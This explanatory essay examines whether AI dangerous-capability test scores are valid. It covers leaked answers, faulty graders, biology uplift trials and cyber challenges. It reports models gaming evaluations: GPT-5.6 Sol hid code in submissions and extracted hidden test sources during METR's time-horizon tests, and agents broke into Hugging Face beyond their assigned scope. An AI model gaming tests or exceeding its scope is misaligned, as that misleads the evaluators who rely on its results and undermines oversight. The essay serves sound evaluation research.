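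Novices also struggle to recognise bad advice. A model that scores 60% on hard questions gets 40% of them wrong, and a person who needs its help usually can't tell which. But they can find out by running the next experiment. If each suggestion has an independent 60% chance of being right and each experiment takes two weeks, solving the problem takes about three weeks on average. At the experts' 22%, it takes about nine weeks. A model could therefore save a good deal of time even if its user can't judge the advice.

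This calculation applies much better to a trained user than to a beginner because it assumes that a correct suggestion works when someone tries it. A beginner is more likely than a competent technician to contaminate the sample, conclude that the advice was wrong and move on to a worse idea.

When SecureBio's experts described a set of samples and a research aim to GPT-5.5, it proposed experiments that largely matched a real, then-unpublished follow-up study. They also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgement. Anthropic similarly concluded that an earlier Claude model comfortably beat experts on the VCT but could not do expert-level science by itself.

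Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices, but OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices. A very high VCT score is fairly good evidence that a model could help a graduate student who already has a laboratory, and much weaker evidence that it has reached the High threshold.

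## Whether a positive result comes from a fault in the test

The three views differ first on how far to trust the score. Anyone who reads a score as a lower bound on capability assumes the model did the work it was scored on. A sceptic wants proof of that, and a cautious developer may strengthen the safeguards before anyone has checked. Checking is usually much cheaper than a laboratory trial, because evaluators already have the questions, the answers and a record of what the model did.

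### The look-up table

If a program contained only a table of the questions in a biological weapons test and their correct answers, it would get a perfect score but could not answer any question from outside the test. A model that understood the subject would get the same score, so evaluators can't tell from the score alone which of the two they have. To conclude that a model has the capability, they must also assume that it would do about as well on questions it has never seen.

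The evidence that current models are not simply look-up tables comes from outside the test. People give models new problems every day, and the models solve many of them. But a model can still act partly as a look-up table on a particular test. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 of 100 questions and can work out half of the other 60. It scores 70%, although it would score only 50% on new questions. If the threshold for a positive result is 60%, this result is a false positive.

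*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) applies a similar idea to test design, treating a benchmark as invalid if a system without the claimed mechanism can pass it. Evaluators can apply this rule by looking for the least capable system that would pass. The rule is stricter than safety requires, because an attacker doesn't care whether a model reasons its way to a working method or remembers it from a paper. A safety evaluation only needs to show whether the success would carry over to the attacker's own case.

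### Leaked answers

Test answers sometimes leak into a model's training data. In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes fixes for 500 real bugs from open-source software projects, and hidden tests check them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced in February 2026 that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of leaks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name that the task description did not clearly call for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the software's release notes.

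OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models for 15 turns per task, varying its approach to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number.

A model can also find the answer during the test. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, uses projects whose stored history may contain the fix. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project history or the web in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

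The score fell much less than the 63% suggests. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered it by only 14. If the other successes were unaffected, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of the retrieved tasks without looking up the answer. A retrieved success therefore doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task itself. The 73.0% may still be too high, since closing the project history doesn't remove fixes that the model memorised in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied fixes.

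Evaluators can check for the first kind of leak by writing new questions and keeping them private, and for the second by repeating the test with the route closed, as Cursor did.

### Guesses and constant answers

Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, compressed a small language model by restricting most of its weights to one of three values, then tested which abilities had survived. On MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions and scored 23%. It also gave a constant answer on CoLA, MRPC and BoolQ, but scored between 63% and 70% because that answer happened to be correct for most of the questions. Someone who saw only the scores on these three tests, and not the answers, might have concluded that the model could judge grammar, recognise paraphrases and understand a passage.

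The guard has two conditions. The score must exceed both chance and the share of the most common answer by at least two standard errors. For a guesser who is right with probability p on each of n questions, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 four-option questions and the correct answers spread evenly, this is 4.3 percentage points, so the model has to score above 33.7%. With 1,000 questions, 27.8% is enough.

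The second condition applies the same margin to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on each type of question. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets all of the "yes" questions and none of the "no" questions right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance. The guard caught all three constant-answer results, and the compressed model passed it on ten other benchmarks.

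A guesser still has about a 2% chance of clearing a margin of two standard errors. If Malik and colleagues had applied only the first condition to their 29 benchmarks, a model guessing on all of them would have had roughly an even chance of passing at least one. The guard also can't detect leaked answers, since a model that has memorised them easily beats chance. Passing shows only that a model isn't guessing, and any alert threshold should require far more than that.

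Models can also guess the answers to some questions without listed options. In CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing published research, Mohl and colleagues found models that reported a p-value (a measure of statistical significance) as "<0.05" without doing the analysis, because so many papers report that value. Evaluators can measure this problem by giving the questions to a model that cannot see the data, since any score it gets does not require the capability being tested.

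### Faulty graders and the SWE-bench audits

OpenAI's two audits in 2026 suggest that faults are common even in tests that the whole industry uses. For SWE-benchVerified, the company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The rest of the 82 had other faults.

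OpenAI chose problems that o3, a good model, often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of all 500. If all of them were impossible and the others sound, an honest model could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. This selection also made the audit likely to miss graders that accept wrong answers, since o3 would have passed those problems easily.

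OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an informal audit of the full set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

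Most of the faults lower scores. The main exception is a grader that checks too little, so that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review for 4.1%. But models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so they must have passed at least a third of the three tasks in ten that were broken. Some of those passes probably came from graders that checked too little, and others may have come from leaked fixes or lucky guesses about what the tests wanted.

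| Fault | Effect on the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | Raises it | Write new questions and keep them private |
| Answers within reach during the test | Raises it | Close the route and repeat the test |
| Guessable answers | Raises it | Compare with a constant answer or a model that can't see the data |
| Grader accepts incomplete work | Raises it | Have experts inspect answers that passed |
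| Forbidden shortcut counted as success | Raises it | Read the transcript, close the loophole and repeat the task |
| Grader demands unstated details | Lowers it | Have experts inspect answers that failed |
| Broken tools | Lowers it | Confirm that a known solution passes in the same environment |

Faults that lower a score can hide a dangerous model, but they can't produce a false positive. How much the faults that raise a score matter depends on the scoring rule. If a grader passes every answer on 9% of tasks, a model that solves 56% of the rest scores 60%. A difference that small changes the result only for a model close to the threshold. But if a single success counts as a positive, one such task is enough to produce a false positive.

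Both audits concern coding benchmarks that thousands of people can inspect. Developers keep many dangerous-capability tests private to prevent leaks and misuse, so fewer outsiders can find the mistakes in them.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also exploit a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

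METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs.

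| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

An example shows why the differences are so large. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a group of long tasks, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 40% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes. Only the last rule gives a rate above 50% and so puts the model's time horizon beyond the length of these tasks.

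METR considers none of its three figures robust, and each has a different weakness. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, which those runs do not show. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and the resulting 270 hours is well beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure. Discarding the runs left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours. Discarding runs would also make the estimate too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

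All three figures depend on METR noticing the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR warns that if later models show less misbehaviour, they may have learned to hide it. Prompts and task wording can also change how often a model cheats.

A developer with an alert threshold of 40 hours would have recorded a negative result under METR's usual rule and a positive one under either of the others. Choosing the rule in advance would prevent the developer from picking the convenient answer, but it wouldn't make the chosen figure accurate. Repeating the tasks with the loopholes closed would help more, because it would show what the model can do on the tasks where it cheated.

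METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the scores, and a trend can't show whether a particular model has jumped ahead of it.

Cheating also distorts comparisons between models, because some cheat far more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety. They were 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. The same loophole could therefore produce a false positive for one model but not for another.

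METR's later tests rely less on automatic grading. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its November results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design an AI evaluation in one new task, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. A model can't pass such a task by finding a hidden answer file, but the score depends on the judgement of a few people.

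### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can find many of these faults by reading the transcript, the record of each step the model took. Mohl and colleagues had five people grade transcripts from 0 (no sign of a fault) to 3 (a fault that affected whether the model passed). The reviewers settled ambiguous cases together. Mohl and colleagues also used AI scanners, because a long run can fill hundreds of millions of tokens (fragments of text), which people are slow to read.

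The share of human-confirmed faults that the scanners found varied greatly. The scanner built on GPT-5.4 found 93% of the guessing problems but only 25% of the cases in which the required answer format was unclear. It found 70% of the leaked answers. Adding a second scanner, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and accepting a flag from either one raised this to 75%, but the pair flagged a fifth of the clean transcripts. Combining the scores so that a flag generally needed support from both scanners reduced false flags to 4% and the share of leaks found to 39%.

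Scanners also lack context. They flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because its tasks require the model to look for information it isn't supposed to have. And no scanner can find a fault that leaves no trace in the transcript, such as some mistakes in the scoring program.

Finding no faults in a sample of transcripts still leaves some doubt about the rest. Mohl and colleagues calculate that people must read about 75 transcripts without finding a fault to show that fewer than 5% are faulty, assuming that they notice 80% of faults. If 5% were faulty, the readers would notice a fault in 4% of transcripts, and the chance of noticing none in 75 would be 0.96^75, or about 5%. A scanner that finds only half of the faults would have to check about 120 transcripts. But when one success is enough for a positive result, the evaluator should read every successful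 run instead of a sample, and there may be only a few.

Removing faulty passes may change the final probability less than expected. In the earlier example, a sensitive test flagged 95 dangerous models and 270 harmless ones. Suppose that 90 of the harmless models passed because of faults and none of the dangerous ones did. A perfect review would remove those 90 and raise the probability that a flagged model is dangerous from 26% to 35%. The other 180 harmless models did what the test required, so reading their transcripts would not clear them.

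### When the shortcut is a dangerous skill

A shortcut can invalidate a test of one capability and still be evidence of another. When GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to learn about METR's tests, the run showed little about its ability to write the required software. But finding a weakness in a computer system and using it to get protected information is much of what an intruder does. An evaluator who only marked the run as a failure would lose that evidence.

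How much a shortcut shows about a model's capability depends on whether it would work outside the test. Reading an answer file that the evaluators forgot to remove takes little skill and would not help anyone attack a real system. A harder case comes from CVE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into a real program called D-Tale and recalled the secret key that the developers had written into the code. Mohl and colleagues' reviewer was unsure whether this was a leak or fair use of public knowledge, and so recorded only a potential fault. Recalling the key is a leak if the test measures whether a model can discover new flaws, but it is part of the capability if the test measures whether a model can attack software that its owners have not updated.

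An evaluator who reinterprets a shortcut in this way has chosen the new meaning after seeing the result, so the new claim needs its own test. OpenAI built one after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, describes it as a difficult or impossible task that tempts the model to go beyond its assigned scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its scope in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. These rates measure how often a model strays, not how well it could break in if told to, so Astra's zero is no evidence that it lacks the skill. noze reports that in another OpenAI evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws.

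## Whether biology test scores carry over to laboratory work

A model's high biology score can be genuine even if the model is of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much the leading models of mid-2025 helped novices. In one study, novices worked on problems on a computer, and they did about five times as well on a written virology test with the models as without them. In the other, novices did practical laboratory work, and those with the models completed the main tasks no more often than those who had only the internet.

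### Novices and models on a written test

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The novices had several AI models for some of the work and only the internet for the rest. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), they scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, compared with about 22% for expert virologists.

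The 5.1% score is close to what guessing would produce. If each question has five statements to judge, as in the earlier illustration, a guesser gets every statement right on about 3% of questions. On the same assumption, the novices judged 55% of statements correctly with the internet and 77% with the models, compared with 74% for the experts. So the models raised novices from little better than guessing to slightly better than experts, at least on a written test.

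The novices still did worse than the models they used would have done alone. Those models included o3 (43.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.6%), which are older than the models that score 55% to 61%, so the gap in a fair comparison is 10 to 16 percentage points rather than about 30.

A novice who pasted every question into o3 and copied the answer would probably have beaten the group's average. That average is about what a novice would score by accepting o3's answer on 58% of the questions and scoring as low as the internet group on the rest. Of the participants with models, 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. When people who know no virology check a correct answer, they will sometimes reject it for a worse one.

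The knowledge is already in the models, so this gap comes from how people use them. Scale AI, the AI data company that ran the study with SecureBio, concludes that a model's capability alone does not determine the risk. A model's own score overstates what a typical novice can currently get from it. But the gap offers little protection, because a novice could close much of it by learning when to trust the model's answers, even if the model itself did not improve.

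Only ten people, none with a scientific background, did the study's written tests. They alternated between working with and without models, which removes differences in ability between the two conditions, but one or two skilled users could still have moved the average a lot. Their answers with models were longer and had the step-by-step style of AI text, so the scores partly measure copying.

On one long virology design task, however, novices scored lower with models (53.4%) than without (58.2%), though the difference was too small to mean much. Everyone on this task had received the main published paper on the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the step where models help most, finding the right source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is only weak evidence. If their explanation is right, a model offers less uplift to an attacker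 who already has the key paper than the VCT scores suggest.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and didn't connect into a single project. The 77 people in the AI group could use AI models and the internet, and the 76 in the internet group could use only the internet.

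The AI group could use any Anthropic, Google or OpenAI model, without safety classifiers. The researchers chose these companies because their models scored well on the VCT and other biology tests, so the trial was a fairly direct check of whether such scores carry over to laboratory work. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could retry as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

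The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The counts for single tasks below were calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet group (76) | AI group (77) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
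| Measuring small volumes | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (7%) | 4 (5%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the difference on this task was significant (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would require a P value below 0.0125, so the benefit is likely but not established.

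Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, warned that the success of any novices at all should not be dismissed, Hindustan Times reports. Nine novices learned all three core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, and five of the nine did so without AI. But they did the tasks separately, and the organisers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so none of them took a virus from sequence to finished product. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

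The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Its members would probably welcome a finding of no uplift. But the researchers registered the trial's main measure in advance, and they registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. This left little room for the funder's interest to affect the main result.

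### What the trial could not detect

Assembling DNA and producing the virus was much harder for novices than the researchers had expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey, taken before the results came out, of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecast completion rate was 12% without models and 27% with them.

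Because so few people finished, the trial had low power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues put it at 36% if the models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks and 73% if they tripled them. From a baseline of 6.6%, doubling the odds gives a completion rate of about 12%, and tripling them gives about 17%. The trial therefore had a 64% chance of missing a near-doubling of the completion rate.

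Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. With about 76 people in each group and a 6.6% baseline, the trial had that chance only if the true completion rate with models was at least about 22% (give or take a point, depending on the statistical test), more than three times the baseline. Detecting a doubling with the same power would have required at least 250 people per group.

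The result is still informative despite the trial's low power, because power describes a trial before anyone has seen the data. The AI group did slightly worse than the internet group, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better. A gain of 15 points, the size the trial could reliably have detected, is well outside that range. A doubling is still possible, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62 and the true baseline may be lower than 6.6%.

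Allowing for uncertainty about the baseline, the result is about 15 times as likely if the models made no difference as if they tripled the completion rate. This likelihood ratio falls to about 4 for a doubling and only 1.7 for a 1.4-fold increase. Someone who thought a tripling and no effect equally probable should now give the tripling about a 6% chance, but the result tells someone undecided between no effect and a 1.4-fold increase very little.

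The trial's organisers interpreted it similarly. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims "some confidence there was not a large effect". In a METR post, Righetti writes that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The interval includes both no effect and a lower chance of success with AI. The analysis is also weaker evidence than a planned one because the researchers chose it after the trial.

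Compounding this figure over several tasks would be a mistake. Three independent tasks, each with a 1.42-fold improvement, would make overall success nearly three times as likely, but the same statistical model estimates only 1.32 for the three core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The 1.42 describes a hypothetical average task, whereas the core tasks include assembling DNA, at which the AI group did slightly worse.

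The AI group also got further into the tasks it did not finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must pass the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries forward. In a separate analysis of how far each person got, the probability of a benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

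Getting further matters if the person has more time, and an attacker isn't limited to eight weeks. Someone stuck at a late step may be closer to success than someone who never ordered the right materials. But an unfinished virus harms nobody, and the trial can't show how many of those who got further would have finished.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI group came to find the models less helpful, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show someone who has never handled living cells what healthy ones look like, which is hard to learn from text.

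Heavier users of the models did not clearly do better at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the models had little to offer. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with anything from 29% lower odds of success to 2.7 times the odds. Participants could also have used the models better, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures help to diagnose a failed experiment. Righetti suspects that many participants were slow to learn how to use the models well. He also expects outside developers to build tools that make a model more useful in the months after its release. If he is right, the trial understates how much the same models could eventually help a novice.

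### A recount of the DNA task

The DNA task looked at first like good evidence that hands-on skill was the barrier, because almost everyone seemed to have the right plan but most failed to carry it out. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, decide how to join them, and then do the work at the bench. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 people in the group succeeded.

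*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) presents a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that changes this interpretation. Many of the 56 participants had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, so the researchers checked participants' notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in the last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task (AI group) | Original count | Recount |
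|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Had the right pieces and a workable method | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate from the last stage before the bench | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

In all, 48 of the 60 failed. By the original count, 44 of them had the right materials, so they appeared to have failed at the lab work itself. By the recount, only 17 of the 48 had a plan that could have worked. The other 31 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempts, which would therefore have failed no matter who carried them out.

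The transcripts show that the models frequently gave wrong advice on choosing the pieces, even though this is a purely computational problem, where a model should be most useful. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices can't see such mistakes, and because the test results came back only after the bench work, they spent a good deal of time on each wrong plan before it failed.

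The recount makes it hard to defend the simple explanation that novices knew what to do in this task but lacked the manual skill. It also shows that part of the gap between test scores and laboratory results arose before the lab work began, in the kind of knowledge the tests are meant to measure. The researchers had picked the models partly for their scores on written questions about assembling DNA. But novices may leave out important details that the experts who write such questions would include, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed badly when given poor prompts.

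Manual skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The 41% success rate may also be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with the wrong plan might have failed at the bench even with the right one. Counting only the last attempt could also mislead, because someone who began with the right pieces, spoiled the work through poor handling and then switched to the wrong ones counts as a planning failure.

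These figures cover only the AI group, so they can't show whether the models' advice was worse than what people found on the internet. In the internet group, 14 people succeeded at the task, compared with 12 in the AI group. If the internet group chose the wrong pieces just as often, the models did no harm but gave no advantage. Either way, wrong advice helps to explain why so few people in the AI group succeeded.

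### Whether newer models would help more

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and respond better to poor prompts. Torres also finds that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. In the internet group, 14 people completed it.

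That would be substantial uplift on one task, but much less on the full sequence of tasks. In the AI group, 14 people produced the harmless virus, which required growing cells first. Four of them also assembled the DNA, so the other ten lacked only that task. If good advice had let 41% of those ten complete it, about four more people would have finished the core tasks, making 8 of 77, or 10%. Five people in the internet group finished them, so the AI group needed 13 for a statistically significant result. The ten were probably more skilled than average and might have done better than 41%, but some may already have had the right plan and failed in the hands-on work.

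Even if a model corrects known mistakes when researchers replay old problems, that does not prove uplift, because a novice might not ask for the right answer, believe it or carry it out. With better plans, more novices would also get to the later steps, where they might meet obstacles that the 2025 participants never reached. These are reasons to run the trial again, which Active Site plans to do. Hindustan Times reported in spring 2026 that follow-up results were due later that year. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have published results yet.

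The evidence on newer models comes mostly from written work. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that PhD-level experts using its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than experts with only the internet. Yet every protocol contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. As in Anthropic's earlier planning trial with novices, a better score for a plan doesn't mean that the plan works. Experts may notice and fix such errors in the lab, which is one reason to expect more uplift for trained people, but Anthropic's test did not include that step.

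### What each view can claim

The trial itself gives the sceptics their strongest support. Novices had eight weeks to use models that beat most virologists on the VCT, with safety classifiers turned off, but they finished the core tasks no more often than people without AI. This is good evidence that a high score on a written test does not by itself predict large uplift for novices.

But the results do not support the stronger claim that a lack of tacit knowledge prevents novices from doing laboratory work. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without one. Far more people failed the DNA task, largely at the planning stage. A sceptic who argues that there is a bottleneck needs to say which step it is, and in this trial an important part of it was planning, which newer models may be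 able to do.

The Scale AI study supports the view that positive results reveal real capability. It shows that people can use a model's knowledge to give much better answers, even when they use the model badly. The recount also gives reason to expect more uplift from later models. For novices using mid-2025 models, though, a laboratory trial is better evidence than any written test, according to SecureBio's own ranking. In the DNA task, the models made mistakes and did worse with novices' questions than their scores on experts' questions had suggested, which is evidence against treating a score as a lower bound on what a novice would receive.

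The case for precaution requires less evidence. This trial could easily have missed a doubling of novices' completion rate, so it cannot rule out meaningful uplift, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. The result should still lower the estimated risk from those models. In the earlier example, a positive test left a 26% chance that a model was dangerous, and safeguards were justified if that chance exceeded 2%. If "dangerous" meant tripling a novice's completion rate, and the alternative were no effect, this trial would reduce the 26% to about 2%. Whether to use those safeguards for a mid-2025 model would then be a close call. For a 2026 model, the developer would have to judge how much of the reduction still applies.

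Neither study tested trained biologists with laboratory access, who would probably avoid several of the failures that held the novices back. Righetti expects trials with them to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define than success with an established method.

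## Whether success on cyber exercises carries over to real attacks

Researchers can check a positive result in cybersecurity faster than one in biology. They can build a copy of a company network from ordinary software, let a model attack it, and reset it afterwards. A model can also carry out the whole attack itself, whereas laboratory work still requires a person or a robot. Most biology tests cover only single skills, but several cyber tests since late 2025 have covered the whole task.

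### Eleven of twelve, then none of thirteen

Gemini 3 Pro set off Google's cyber alert in November 2025, and Google followed up with harder tests. Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, asking experts what each stage cost the attackers and how far AI might reduce that cost. It identified four key skills: finding information about a target, building tools, using them, and staying hidden. It then worked with an outside partner to develop 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. Each challenge covers one difficult step, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a known flaw). Google gives models between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty (Gemini 3 Pro had 75), and counts the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeds.

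Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and passed the alert threshold. It solved two of the 11 by an unintended shortcut. Google counted both because its experts read the transcripts, found that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and judged that the model could probably have solved them as intended. A score of nine would probably still have passed the threshold, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached it. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps per attempt and had extra tools, including web search.

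Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 newer challenges that each simulate a whole attack. The model might have to explore a network, break into one machine, map what lies behind it and break into a second. It finished none of the 13, though Google described these results as preliminary.

The two scores are compatible. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and the model has the same chance of success at each stage. It gets 75 attempts, each starting from the beginning.

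| Success rate per stage | Chance of solving a one-stage challenge at least once | Chance of finishing the four-stage attack at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | less than 0.01% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 0.7% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 46% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99% |

A model with only trace capability at every stage, succeeding in 3% to 10% of attempts, would solve nearly all the single-stage challenges at least once in 75 attempts but complete almost no full attacks. Google found this pattern, but it published only whether the model solved each challenge, so a solved challenge could mean anything from one success in 75 attempts to 75. The model might instead have been reliable at most stages and always failed at one.

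Thirteen challenges are also a small sample. If the model could complete a fifth of all attacks of this kind, it would still fail every one in a random set of 13 about 5% of the time.

A model reaches Google's capability threshold if it provides enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional severe harm. Google's experts concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this threshold, and the 13 failures were the main published reason. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones, which Google considered consistent with its own results.

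The conclusion is reasonable, but the failures don't fully support it, because Google treats the danger as a reduction in the attacker's costs, and a model can reduce costs without finishing an attack. If an attack costs $500,000, including $200,000 for exploits, a model that writes the exploits saves the attacker up to 40%, yet might finish none of the 13 challenges. Google doesn't state how large a saving would reach the threshold. The failures are therefore good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence that it would be little help to a competent criminal group.

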